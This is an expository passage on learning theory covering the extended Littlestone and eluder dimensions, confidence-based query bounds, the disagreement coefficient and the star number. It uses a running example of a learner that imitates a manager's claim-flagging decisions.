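The opponent's plan can be described as a tree. Each branching point is a situation whose answer is open, with one branch for "yes" and one for "no". If the learner gives an answer, the opponent declares the opposite answer true and follows that branch. If the learner says "I don't know", the opponent follows the branch that the plan specifies for that point. The extended Littlestone dimension E(V, k) of a set of rules V is the largest m for which some plan forces every learner that makes at most k mistakes to either err or say "I don't know" in at least m rounds.

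Zhang and Chaudhuri's optimal learner attains this number. In each round it proceeds as follows:

1. If all surviving rules agree, it gives their common answer.
2. If they disagree and it has no mistakes left, it says "I don't know".
3. If they disagree and it has mistakes left, it works out what each choice could leave it with. After a wrong "yes", the rules that say "no" remain, with one mistake fewer. After a wrong "no", the rules that say "yes" remain, also with one mistake fewer. After a query, either group may remain, with the allowance untouched. The learner makes the choice with the smallest extended Littlestone dimension in its worst case.

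Suppose the learner may make one mistake on the nine thresholds for claim sizes 1 to 8. When size 5 arrives, the correct answer is "yes" under thresholds 1 to 5 and "no" under thresholds 6 to 9. A wrong "yes" would leave four thresholds and no more mistakes allowed, so the learner could need up to three more queries. A wrong "no" would leave five thresholds, and it could need up to four. The learner therefore asks, because a query leaves at most five thresholds with the one mistake still allowed, and that takes at most two more rounds.

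The manager says "no", which leaves thresholds 6 to 9. If size 8 comes next, the answer is "no" only under threshold 9. The learner risks answering "yes" because a mistake would leave only that threshold, with nothing more to ask. In any run on these sizes, its mistakes and queries total at most three, whereas a learner that may not make mistakes can need eight queries.

For N thresholds, Zhang and Chaudhuri give the value as the largest t with

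1 + C(t, 1) + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, k+1) ≤ N

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of t. The table compares this value with the bound for arbitrary classes of the same size, for 1,001 thresholds on 1,000 points.

| Mistakes allowed | Bound for any class of 1,001 rules (queries only) | Exact value for thresholds (queries plus mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 63 | 44 |
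| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 4 | 19 | 10 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the first mistake. In the last row, the learner can go with the majority every time, and 9 is the Littlestone dimension of the class. The first row is the eluder dimension. With no mistakes left, Zhang and Chaudhuri's formula for a finite class of more than one rule becomes

E(V, 0) = 1 + the largest E(V′, 0)

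where V′ is what remains of V after either answer to a situation that is still open, and a single rule has value 0. This builds a longest eluder sequence one answer at a time. As the allowance grows, the extended Littlestone dimension therefore falls from the eluder dimension to the Littlestone dimension.

The number of questions can also fall abruptly as more mistakes are allowed. Suppose there are infinitely many suppliers and the manager flags at most three of them. If the learner may make two mistakes, an opponent can force it to ask without limit, because after two wrong guesses any new supplier might be the third flagged one. A learner allowed three mistakes never has to ask, because it can answer "no" for every supplier it doesn't already know is flagged and be wrong at most three times.

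If the manager flags one recurring claim at random with an unknown probability, the method of Li, Littman and Walsh needs about ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) queries to estimate that probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 queries, compared with one for a fixed answer. For K candidate rules that predict probabilities, the guarantee in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) is proportional to (K/ε²) · ln(K/δ), whereas enumeration with fixed answers needs at most K − 1 queries.

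## The eluder dimension for predicted probabilities and other numbers

When a manager flags a certain kind of claim about 70 percent of the time, a learner has no fixed answer to copy, so the best it can do is predict the probability of a "yes". The learner's class consists of functions that assign each situation a number from 0 to 1, and the target is the function that gives the manager's true probabilities. The same theory covers other numerical predictions, such as the sum she will reimburse.

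Exact agreement is the wrong test for such functions. The learner sees only "yes" or "no", and no finite number of these answers can rule out 0.7001 when the true probability is 0.7. Exact agreement also counts differences too small to matter. Suppose the functions in the class can give each of 1,000 suppliers any probability between 0.499 and 0.501. No supplier's value follows from the others, so the eluder dimension under exact agreement is 1,000. Yet a learner can predict 0.5 for every supplier without asking and be off by at most 0.001.

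### A definition with a tolerance

Fix a class C, a target f in C and a tolerance ε. A list of situations x₁, …, xₙ is an ε-eluder sequence around f if for every i from 1 to n the class contains a witness hᵢ with

(hᵢ(x₁) − f(x₁))² + … + (hᵢ(xᵢ₋₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁))² ≤ ε² and |hᵢ(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)| > ε

So a new situation counts if some function stays close to the target on all earlier situations taken together but differs from it by more than ε on the new one. The ε-eluder dimension e(ε) is the length of the longest sequence of such situations around any target in C, at tolerance ε or any larger tolerance.

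The witness's squared errors on all the earlier situations must add up to at most ε². At ε = 0.1 this limit is 0.01, which allows an error of 0.1 on one earlier situation, 0.05 on four, or 0.01 on a hundred. If all functions take only the values 0 and 1 and ε is below 1, a single disagreement exceeds the limit, and the definition reduces to the one for yes-or-no rules.

The definition takes the maximum over all larger tolerances so that e(ε) never rises as ε grows. Without the maximum it could rise, because a larger tolerance lets two functions differ more on earlier situations, although it also requires them to differ more on the new one. Suppose three functions make the predictions (0, 0), (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1) on two situations. At tolerance 0.1 the longest sequence has length 1, because any two of these functions differ by at least 0.3 on both situations. At tolerance 0.5 the length is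 2, because (0.3, 1) now counts as close to (0, 0) on the first situation but still differs from it by 1 on the second.

Hanneke uses this version, with a fixed target, as do Li and colleagues. In the original, a situation counts if the class contains two functions that are close on the earlier situations and more than ε apart on the new one. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) also uses the original.

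The original dimension is never smaller than the fixed-target one, and it can be larger. Suppose ε = 0.1 and three functions A, B and C make these predictions:

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All three situations count in the original version, where the pair is A and C for situation 1, A and B for situation 2, and B and C for situation 3. With a fixed target, the length can't exceed the number of functions minus one, just as for yes-or-no rules, so here it is at most 2. Li and colleagues report that with pairs, the limit for N functions is N(N − 1)/2, and that some classes reach it.

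*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) applies the fixed-target version to the probability that a person prefers one answer to another.

### From the dimension to a number of queries

When answers are noisy, a single query no longer settles a situation, as each query in an eluder sequence does when answers are fixed. Russo and Van Roy therefore use a counting lemma to relate the dimension to the number of queries.

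The learner first finds the best fit, which is the function with the smallest sum of squared errors on the answers so far. It then keeps as plausible every function whose total squared distance from the best fit, over the situations it has asked about, is at most the confidence radius β. The learner asks whenever two plausible functions differ by more than ε on the current situation. Otherwise it predicts with any plausible function, and the prediction is within ε of the true value as long as the target is plausible.

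Let D be the ε-eluder dimension in the original version with pairs. If β never decreases and has reached β_T by round T, the lemma is

number of rounds up to T with a gap above ε ≤ (4β_T/ε² + 1) · D

Russo and Van Roy's learner sees an outcome in every round. The proof also works for a learner that sees answers only when it asks, because that learner asks in every round that the lemma counts.

In the proof, a new situation depends on a group of earlier situations if any two functions in the class whose squared differences on the group sum to at most ε² also differ by at most ε on the new situation.

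1. Suppose two plausible functions differ by more than ε on the current situation, and this situation depends on K separate groups of earlier queries. The two functions must then have a total squared distance above ε² on each group, and so above Kε² overall. But each lies within √β_T of the best fit, so they lie within 2√β_T of each other, and their total squared distance is at most 4β_T. Hence K < 4β_T/ε².
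2. Now take all m situations with a gap above ε and sort them into K boxes, where K is the largest whole number with K·D < m. Put each situation, in order of arrival, into any box whose contents it does not depend on. The contents of each box form an ε-eluder sequence, so no box can hold more than D situations. Together the boxes hold at most K·D, which is less than m, so at some point a situation fits in none of them. That situation depends on the contents of all K boxes.
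3. By the choice of K, m/D − 1 ≤ K, and by step 1, K < 4β_T/ε². Therefore m < (4β_T/ε² + 1) · D.

A similar bound holds for the fixed-target dimension. If two plausible functions differ by more than ε, at least one of them differs from the target by more than ε/2. As long as the target is plausible, the same argument gives a bound of (16β_T/ε² + 1) · e(ε/2).

For a class of N functions, Russo and Van Roy set β = 8σ² ln(N/δ), where σ measures the size of the noise. The target then remains plausible in every round with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For yes-or-no answers, σ is at most 1/2, so β = 2 ln(N/δ) is enough. With 1,000 functions and δ = 0.025, β is about 21.2. At ε = 0.1, the lemma's bound is then 8,478 queries per unit of dimension, so a class with dimension 10 could need almost 85,000. Doubling the tolerance to 0.2 lowers the bound to about 2,120 per unit.

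The simplest case shows where these large numbers come from. Suppose one kind of claim keeps recurring, and the candidates for the probability of a flag are 1,000 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. There is only one situation, so the dimension is 1. After n answers, the plausible values lie within √(β/n) of the best fit. If the best fit is near one half, the learner asks more than 8,000 times before the gap between the highest and lowest plausible values drops to 0.1. The lemma is almost exact here, so the high count comes from β. By the formula for one recurring claim, 738 answers are enough to estimate a single probability to the same precision, 0.05 either way, with 95 percent confidence. The learner needs a larger β because its guarantee must hold in every round and for every candidate at once.

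Simulations by Russo and Van Roy suggest that radii from theory are also wider than necessary in practice. The simulations compared methods for choosing among 100 actions described by ten features. Over 1,000 rounds, one method with a radius from theory earned an average of 198.7 fewer units of reward than always choosing the best action would have. The same kind of method fell short by 68.9 units when its radius was tuned by trial and error.

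### Linear functions

Suppose each situation x has a vector φ(x) of d numerical features, and every function in the class is a weighted sum θ · φ(x). The vectors φ(x) have length at most 1 and the weight vectors θ have length at most S. Without noise, d exact values determine every prediction. With a tolerance ε, the dimension also depends on ε, but only logarithmically.

Consider two functions whose weights differ by ρ. Their predictions on x differ by ρ · φ(x), and the length of ρ is at most 2S. If their total squared distance on the earlier situations is at most ε², then ρ lies in the ellipsoid

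ρᵀVρ ≤ 2ε², where V = λI + Σ φ(xⱼ)φ(xⱼ)ᵀ and λ = (ε/2S)²

The sum in V runs over the earlier situations, and I is the identity matrix. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that earlier situations have covered well and wide in the others. Russo and Van Roy derive their bound by tracking how fast the ellipsoid shrinks.

1. Suppose some ρ in the ellipsoid makes the two predictions differ by more than ε on a new situation with features φ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (ρ · φ)² ≤ (ρᵀVρ)(φᵀV⁻¹φ) ≤ 2ε² · φᵀV⁻¹φ, so φᵀV⁻¹φ must be more than 1/2.
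2. Adding the new situation to V multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ, which is more than 3/2. The volume of the ellipsoid therefore falls by at least 18 percent.
3. The determinant can't keep growing at this rate. Each situation adds at most 1 to the sum of the eigenvalues of V, and for a given sum their product is largest when they are all equal. After m situations the determinant is thus at most (λ + m/d)ᵈ.
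4. It started at λᵈ, so λᵈ(3/2)ᵐ ≤ (λ + m/d)ᵈ, which gives (3/2)^(m/d) ≤ 1 + (2S/ε)² · m/d.

The left side grows exponentially in m/d and the right side only linearly, so m/d can't exceed some multiple of log(1/ε). Russo and Van Roy's explicit version is

D ≤ 3d · (e/(e − 1)) · ln(3 + 3(2S/ε)²) + 1

where e is the base of natural logarithms. (If the feature vectors can have length up to γ, the proof requires Sγ in place of S, although the published formula leaves γ out.) For ten features, S = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 337, and solving the inequality in step 4 directly gives 224. A tolerance ten times finer adds only about 219 to the formula's value.

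Up to logarithmic factors, the confidence radius for linear functions is also of order d, so the counting lemma limits the number of queries to order d²/ε².

### Generalized linear functions

A weighted sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so models of probabilities usually pass it through an increasing curve g, called the link function. The most common choice is the logistic curve g(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). A class of functions that apply g to a weighted sum is called a generalized linear model.

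The proof for linear functions carries over once the slope of g is known. Let the slope lie between a and b, with a above 0, and let r = b/a. On earlier situations the slope may have been as low as a, so two functions with similar predictions may have weighted sums that differ by 1/a times as much. On the new situation the slope may be as high as b, which magnifies the difference again. Step 1 then yields only φᵀV⁻¹φ ≥ 1/(2r²), and each new situation multiplies the determinant by as little as 1 + 1/(2r²). The number of situations can grow by a factor of about r², and Russo and Van Roy's bound becomes

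D ≤ 3dr² · (e/(e − 1)) · ln(3r² + 3r²(2Sb/ε)²) + 1

This factor can be large for people who are nearly certain of most of their answers. With S = 4, the logistic curve covers probabilities from about 2 to 98 percent. Its slope is 0.25 in the middle and about 0.018 at the ends, so r² is about 200. For ten features and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 118,000, compared with 337 for a straight line with slope 0.25.

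*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) bounds the reward a learner loses while exploring. The bound is proportional to r rather than r² because it depends on the square root of the dimension. If the slope can be zero, as with the ReLU function common in neural networks, r is infinite and the argument gives no bound.

### Kernels and information gain

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two situations are. Predicting with a kernel amounts to using a weighted sum of features that may be infinite in number, so a bound proportional to d is useless. Huang, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension*, replace d with a measure of how much a set of observations reveals. For situations x₁, …, x_T, the information gain is

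log det(I + K_T/λ)

where K_T is the table of similarities between the T situations and λ = (ε/2S)² as before. If all T situations are the same and K(x, x) = 1, the gain is log(1 + T/λ), which grows slowly because each repetition reveals less. If the situations have nothing in common, the gain is T · log(1 + 1/λ), which grows in proportion to T.

The critical information gain at level c is the smallest k for which no k situations have a gain above ck. With that many observations, the average gain per observation is at most c. Huang and colleagues prove that the ε-eluder dimension is smaller than the critical gain at level log(3/2). This follows from the determinant argument again, because each situation in an eluder sequence multiplies the determinant by more than 3/2, which raises the gain by more than log(3/2).

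Huang and colleagues also prove a converse. A situation that raises the gain by more than log 2 is ε-independent of the earlier ones, so it can extend an eluder sequence. For any level c above log 2, the dimension is therefore greater than a fraction of the critical gain at that level. They describe the two quantities as equivalent up to constant factors, but the fraction in their lower bound shrinks in proportion to 1/log(1/ε).

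The result turns known facts about kernels into bounds on the dimension. The importance of a kernel's features often falls off like 1/iᵖ for the i-th feature. If d numbers describe each situation, the bounds that Huang and colleagues cite put the dimension at no more than the order of

(1/ε)^(2(p + d)/(p(p − 1)))

up to logarithms. With p = 4 and d = 2 this is 1/ε, so a tolerance ten times finer makes the bound about ten times larger. With p = 4 and d = 10 it becomes about 215 times larger. For finitely many features the same change only adds a constant.

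### Classes that finitely many functions can cover

Huang and colleagues knew of no common class with the structure of a vector space whose eluder dimension was bounded, apart from kernel classes. Hanneke later found a general test for finiteness. A finite set of functions covers a class uniformly at scale α if every function in the class is within α of one of them on every situation. Let N(α) be the smallest number of functions that can do this, or infinity if no finite number can. For functions with values between 0 and 1, Hanneke proves that

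- if N(ε) is infinite, then e(ε) is infinite;
- if N(δε) is finite for some δ below 1/2, then e(ε) is finite.

The test is inconclusive if finite covers exist at scale ε but not at any scale below ε/2. Applied at every scale, however, it shows that the dimension is finite at every tolerance exactly when finite uniform covers exist at every scale.

To prove the second statement, take δ = 1/4 and assign each witness in an eluder sequence to a covering function within ε/4 of it. Two witnesses with the same covering function are within ε/2 of each other everywhere. Each witness is more than ε from the target on its own situation, so any later witness in the same group is more than ε/2 from the target on that situation. Each earlier member of the group therefore adds more than ε²/4 to the later witness's sum of squared differences from the target, which can be at most ε². A group can therefore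 have at most four members, so e(ε) ≤ 4 · N(ε/4).

Hanneke's lower bound on e(ε) is 2 ln N(3ε) / ln((4/ε²) · ln N(3ε)), rounded down. It can be far below the upper bound. At ε = 0.1, a class that needs a million functions for a cover at scale 0.3 has dimension at least 3, while a class that a million functions cover at scale 0.025 has dimension at most four million.

Hanneke notes that many common classes have no finite uniform cover. For example, two different thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 give opposite answers for every size between them. The two functions therefore differ by 1 somewhere, however close the thresholds are, so no finite set of functions can cover the class at any scale below 1/2. Smoothing the jump helps only if the steepness of the curves is limited. Linear functions with infinitely many features also have no finite uniform cover, because one function may put all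 its weight on the first feature, another on the second, and so on. Kernel classes avoid this problem only if the later features become unimportant fast enough.

A learner that sees random draws doesn't need a uniform cover, because two functions that differ only on rare situations are close on average. If every size is equally likely, ten thresholds at 0.05, 0.15 and so on to 0.95 cover all thresholds on the interval to within an average distance of 0.05.

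### Localization

The bound for generalized linear models contains a factor r². Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) show in *Eluder dimension* that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable for logistic models. They study a learner that chooses actions to keep its costs low. They replace squared distance with excess loss, which is how much worse a function's predictions score on average than the target's.

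For the logistic link, with weights of length up to S ≥ 4, at least two features and ε ≤ 1/8, they prove that the dimension can be as large as

((d − 1)/(4m)) · exp(m/4300), where m is the smaller of d − 1 and S rounded down

The growth is exponential, but the constants are too small for the formula to matter in practice. A more general theorem in the same paper gives better constants for large S. It guarantees a dimension of about 2.5 with 101 features and S = 100, and about 4,600 with 401 features and S = 400, but at that S the logistic curve reaches probabilities near e⁻⁴⁰⁰. The theorem proves that the global dimension eventually grows exponentially in S, but it doesn't show that the dimension is large for a model whose probabilities run from 2 to 98 percent.

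Bakhtiari and colleagues avoid the growth by limiting the tolerances. The ordinary dimension takes the longest sequence over all tolerances from ε upwards, while their localized dimension takes it only over tolerances from ε to a cap σ. A low cap keeps the witnesses close to the target, where the slope of the link function is nearly the same, and excludes those far away, where it may be very different. If σ is at most about a quarter of the smallest slope, the localized dimension of a logistic class is at most of order d · log(1 + S²/ε), with no factor for the ratio of slopes.

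The repair matters most when the best action has a low cost. Suppose the cost is a complaint, and the best action leads to a complaint in one of every 1,000 cases. A learner's total excess cost over n rounds should then be of order √(n/1000) rather than √n. The bound with the localized dimension keeps this improvement, but the bound with the global dimension loses it, because it contains a factor that can grow as fast as the best action's cost shrinks.

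The bound still depends on the slope through a separate term of the form (4β/σ + 1) times the dimension at scale σ. This term has the same form as the counting lemma and covers the rounds in which the learner's functions may still be far from the target. For logistic models it grows like eˢ, up to smaller factors, but only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Similarly, a learner that asks when unsure would benefit from localization only after it had made enough queries to get close to the target.

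### A smaller dimension for finding good actions

*A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, June 2023) introduced the dissimilarity dimension, which is never larger than the eluder dimension and is sometimes far smaller. The learner looks for an unknown target by proposing alternatives and observing a noisy score for how similar each one is to the target. The dimension is the length d of the longest list of alternatives that meets two conditions. Each alternative must score at least α if it is the target. Every alternative's score against each later one must also lie within ε/√d of a single value, the same for the whole list, that is at least ε below α.

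For the task of finding a point on a sphere in n dimensions from inner products, the dissimilarity dimension is at most 4n + 3 at every tolerance ε, but the bound on the eluder dimension of linear functions grows with log(1/ε).

A smaller dimension doesn't automatically give a better guarantee. With noisy scores, Brukhim and colleagues bound the number of proposals that fall more than ε short of α by a multiple of d^2.5/ε², where d is the dissimilarity dimension, whereas the bound in the counting lemma is linear in the eluder dimension. Their bound also counts poor proposals rather than rounds in which the learner is unsure. A learner can find an excellent action while knowing little about most others, but an imitator has to predict the human's answer in whatever situation comes up. The dissimilarity dimension therefore doesn't limit how often an imitator must ask.

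The eluder dimension is still in use. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (October 2026) pairs it with a variant that bounds the sum of the squared gaps between plausible functions over all rounds, whereas the counting lemma bounds the number of rounds with a large gap.

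## The disagreement coefficient and the star number

The eluder dimension and the KWIK dimension both assume an opponent picks the situations. If each situation is an independent draw from a fixed distribution P, a long eluder sequence may be very unlikely to turn up in the right order, so its length is a poor guide to how often the learner asks. The probability of a query is then the probability that the next situation lies in the region of disagreement. The disagreement coefficient bounds this probability.

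### Definition

Let f be the target. The error of a rule g is the probability that g and f give different answers to a situation drawn from P. Let B(f, r) be the set of rules in the class with error at most r. The disagreement coefficient down to radius r₀ is

θ(r₀) = the largest value of P(DIS(B(f, r))) / r over all r > r₀

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) uses this definition and sets the coefficient to 1 if every ratio is less than 1.

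Each rule in B(f, r) differs from the target on at most a fraction r of situations, but different rules may differ from it on different situations, and the region of disagreement contains them all. When a learner has narrowed the class to rules with error at most 1 percent, a coefficient of 2 limits this region to 2 percent of situations, and halving the error halves that limit. With a coefficient of 100, the region may include every situation.

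The coefficient is easy to find for thresholds. Suppose claim sizes are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 dollars and the manager flags everything from 600 dollars up. The rules with error at most 5 percent are the thresholds from 550 to 650 dollars. They disagree only about sizes in that range, which holds 10 percent of claims. The ratio of that 10 percent to the 5 percent radius is 2, and it stays 2 for every smaller radius.

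Hanneke introduced the coefficient in 2007 to analyze CAL and similar methods. In *Activized Learning* (2011), Hanneke notes that it is often fairly easy to calculate when the rules have a natural geometric description and the distribution is smooth.

### The number of queries CAL makes on random situations

Hanneke mentions "mellow" as a common description of CAL, because it makes no effort to seek out especially informative situations. Its expected number of queries follows from the coefficient and the VC dimension d of the class:

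1. After t rounds, CAL knows the target's answers to all t situations, because it has either asked for each one or deduced it. Every surviving rule therefore agrees with the target on t random draws.
2. A rule with a large error is unlikely to pass that test. By a standard bound, with probability at least 1 − δ every survivor has error at most r_t = (2/t) · (d · log₂(5.44t/d) + log₂(2/δ)).
3. In that case all survivors lie in B(f, r_t), and their region of disagreement has probability at most θ · r_t. The chance of a query in round t + 1 is therefore at most θ · r_t + δ.
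4. Set δ = 1/t and add up the rounds. The sum of (log t)/t over T rounds is of order (log T)², so the expected number of queries is at most of order θ · d · (log T)².

Since r_t never falls below 1/T, we only need the coefficient for radii of at least 1/T. If it is bounded there, the share of rounds with a query falls towards zero.

### Thresholds in random order

For thresholds, a symmetry argument gives a much better count. The learner asks in round t only if the new claim lies between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes" so far. The claim must therefore be closer to the manager's threshold than all earlier claims on its side. Among the first t claims, at most two are the closest on their side, one below the threshold and one above it. Any of the t claims is equally likely to have arrived last, so the chance of a query in round t is at most 2/t. The first round always brings a query,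 and a million rounds bring at most

1 + 2 · (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 28

queries in expectation. The general argument, with θ = 2 and d = 1, gives about 1,200. Going from a million rounds to a billion adds only about 14 queries.

If claim sizes can be any number, an opponent who picks them can force the same learner to ask in all million rounds and every round after that.

The symmetry argument holds whenever every order of the claims is equally likely, so it also covers a shuffled backlog of a million claims. But the office cannot shuffle claims that it has to decide as they come in. A learner that can choose the order could settle the whole backlog with 20 queries by binary search, wherever the threshold is.

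### Rare exceptions

Random order does not help with the class of single exceptions. Suppose claims come equally often from n suppliers and the manager flags at most one of them. If she flags none, every other rule has error 1/n. For a radius below 1/n, B(f, r) contains only the target. At radius 1/n it contains the whole class, whose rules disagree about every supplier, so the coefficient is 1 divided by 1/n, or n. If she flags one supplier, the coefficient is n/2, because most other rules have error 2/n.

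With 1,000 suppliers and no exceptions, even an error limit of 0.1 percent leaves the answer undetermined in every situation. The learner has to ask about each supplier the first time it appears, so it makes about 632 queries in the first 1,000 claims.

The coefficient depends on the distribution as well as the class. Suppose half of all claims come from one supplier, a quarter from another, an eighth from a third, and so on. With no exceptions the coefficient is now 2, however many suppliers there are, because the suppliers that each send at most a fraction r of the claims send at most 2r in total. In a million claims, the learner meets and asks about only around 20 suppliers on average.

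*Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2023) studies a learner that must be accurate for each of G groups of people, whose distributions may differ. If the class contains a perfect rule for each group, though perhaps not the same rule for all, then on the order of G · d · θ labels are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where θ is the largest disagreement coefficient of any group. One difficult group therefore raises the bound for all of them.

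### Half-spaces

Suppose d numerical features describe each situation, and a rule answers "yes" if a weighted sum of them is positive. Such a rule is a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. The class of these rules has VC dimension d. If the situations are uniformly distributed on the surface of a sphere, the disagreement coefficient is of order √d.

Two half-spaces whose weight vectors form an angle α disagree with probability α/π, so B(f, r) contains the rules whose weight vectors lie within an angle πr of the target's. Tilting the target's boundary by up to πr can change the answer only for situations within that angle of the boundary, so the region of disagreement is a band around the boundary.

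When the dimension d is large, most of the sphere's surface lies close to any given boundary, typically at a distance of about 1/√d. A narrow band of half-width πr therefore has probability of about √(2πd) · r, and dividing by r gives a coefficient of about 2.5√d.

For 100 features this is about 25. The general bound on CAL's queries is of order d^1.5 · (log T)². After a million rounds, the bound in step 3 still allows a query in about 8 percent of rounds, and it takes about ten million rounds to fall to 1 percent.

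### The star number

The coefficient √d applies to one particular distribution. To find the worst distribution for a class, Hanneke and Yang introduced the star number. It is the size s of the largest set of situations x₁, …, x_s for which the class contains a target f and witnesses h₁, …, h_s with

hᵢ(xⱼ) = f(xⱼ) for every j ≠ i, and hᵢ(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)

Such a set is a star set around f. Each situation's witness must agree with the target on all the other situations in the set, whereas in an eluder sequence it must agree only on the earlier ones. Any one answer can therefore change while the rest stay fixed, so the learner has to ask about every situation in a star set, whatever order they arrive in.

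The star number for thresholds is 2. One size on each side of the cut-off makes a star set, but two sizes on the same side cannot both belong to one, since any threshold that changes the answer for the size farther from the cut-off also changes it for the nearer one. The star number is n for the class in which at most one of n suppliers is an exception.

Slightly richer classes can have an infinite star number. If the manager flags claims between a lower and an upper limit, she might flag only a single size, so any number of sizes can form a star set. A minimum width for the flagged range makes the star number finite again. If claims go up to 1,000 dollars and the range is at least 100 dollars wide, the star number is between 20 and 22 by Hanneke and Yang's bounds.

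Half-spaces in the plane whose boundaries need not pass through the origin also have an infinite star number. However many points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. With three features, the same construction works for boundaries through the origin if the circle lies in a plane that misses the origin.

### The worst disagreement coefficient

Hanneke and Yang prove that the largest coefficient over all distributions and all targets in the class is

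max θ(ε) = min(s, 1/ε)

and that for ε = 0 it is exactly s. The limit 1/ε is there because no region has a probability above 1.

One direction is easy. Take a largest star set and make its situations equally likely. Each witness then has error 1/s, and together the witnesses disagree with the target everywhere, so the ratio at radius 1/s is s. For the other direction, the proof is short if the class is finite:

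1. Fix a distribution, a target f and a radius r. For each rule in B(f, r), mark the set of situations on which it differs from f. Together these sets cover the region of disagreement, because if two rules disagree, at least one of them differs from f.
2. Drop sets one at a time as long as the rest still cover the region. Suppose k sets remain. Each has probability at most r, so the region has probability at most kr.
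3. Each remaining set contains a situation that no other remaining set covers, since otherwise it could go too. These k situations form a star set around f, with the corresponding rules as witnesses. Hence k ≤ s, and the ratio of the region's probability to r is at most s.

According to Hanneke and Yang, almost all measures that earlier researchers had used to analyze active learning have the star number as their worst-case value. (In active learning, the learner chooses which labels to request.)

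The star number also generalizes the symmetry argument for thresholds. Take the first t situations and pick out those whose answers do not follow from the other t − 1. They form a star set around the target, so there are at most s of them. CAL asks in round t only if the latest situation is one of these, and each of the t situations is equally likely to be the latest. The chance of a query is therefore at most s/t, and over T rounds

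expected number of queries ≤ s · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T)

This bound holds for every distribution and omits the VC dimension and the second logarithm that appear in the disagreement coefficient bound. The coefficient is still useful when the star number is infinite, as for half-spaces, or when the actual distribution is much easier than the worst one.

The star number also limits how much of its record a learner needs to keep. Hanneke reports that any set of the human's answers has a subset of at most s answers that leaves the same version space as the whole set. For thresholds, the largest "no" and the smallest "yes" are enough, even after a million claims.

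The star number also limits a learner that is free to choose its questions. Hanneke and Yang consider the best possible learner that sees a large supply of unlabeled situations, may request labels in any order, and aims for a rule with error at most ε. If s and d are finite, the number of labels it needs grows only with log(1/ε). If s is infinite, the number grows at least in proportion to 1/ε for the worst distributions, so the learner does hardly better than one that receives labels for random situations. Half-spaces and flagged ranges of arbitrary width are both hard by this standard.

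### How the measures compare

| Class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Star number | Eluder dimension | Disagreement coefficient, uniform draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on 1,000 points | 1 | 9 | 2 | 1,000 | 2 |
| At most one exception among 1,000 points | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All labelings of 10 points | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Parities over 10 bits | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

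The last column gives the coefficient for the hardest target when all situations are equally likely. For the parities it is only about 2. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all situations, so any rule with error below one half is the target. The distribution that raises the coefficient to 10 draws only the ten settings with a single switch up.

Like the Littlestone dimension, the star number never exceeds the eluder dimension, because a star set in any order is an eluder sequence. The star number is at least the VC dimension, since if every combination of answers on a set is possible, any one answer can change while the others stay the same. The star number can be smaller than the Littlestone dimension, as it is for thresholds, or larger, as it is for single exceptions.

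Li and colleagues bound the eluder dimension of a class using its star number and its longest threshold pattern. A threshold pattern is an eluder sequence where each witness differs from the target on its own situation and on all later ones. Suppose each pair of situations in an eluder sequence is joined by a red line if the earlier one's witness agrees with the target on the later one, and by a blue line if it differs. By Ramsey's theorem, any 4ᵐ situations include m joined only by lines of one color. If the lines are red, these m situations form a star set, and if they are blue, a threshold pattern. So if no star set or threshold pattern in the class is longer than m, the eluder dimension is at most 4ᵐ. Li and colleagues also show that the gap can be exponential, since some classes with eluder dimension N have star sets and threshold patterns no longer than a constant multiple of log N.

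### Star number times Littlestone dimension

A large class cannot have both a small star number and a small Littlestone dimension. For a class of N rules with K possible answers, star number s and Littlestone dimension L, Hanneke proves that

s · L ≥ log_K N

A class of a million yes-or-no rules with star number 2, for example, must have a Littlestone dimension of at least 10.

In the proof, a learner can ask about any situation until it has identified the target. It needs at least log_K N questions in the worst case, since m answers can distinguish at most Kᵐ rules. To get an upper limit, the learner keeps a provisional rule made up of the predictions of a guesser that errs at most L times. Hanneke and Yang showed that there is always a set of at most s situations such that, if the human's answers to them all match the provisional rule, at most one rule in the class is left. The learner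 asks about those situations. If all the answers match, it has found the target. Otherwise it has found a mistake in the provisional rule, and the guesser updates. The guesser makes at most L mistakes, and after the Lth only one rule is left, so s · L questions are enough.

It follows that no infinite class with finitely many answers has both a finite star number and a finite Littlestone dimension. Thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 have star number 2 and infinite Littlestone dimension. The class with infinitely many suppliers and at most one exception has an infinite star number and Littlestone dimension 1. For an infinite class with finitely many answers, either an opponent can force unlimited mistakes on a learner that guesses, or under some distributions the hypotheses not yet ruled out disagree on almost every case until the learner's remaining error is tiny.

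Hanneke points out that an infinite class cannot allow both private learning and large savings from choosing which labels to request. He considers approximate differential privacy, which requires that a learner's output hardly depend on any one example in its data. A class that allows private learning in this sense must have a finite Littlestone dimension, while large label savings require a finite star number.

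### The version for numerical predictions

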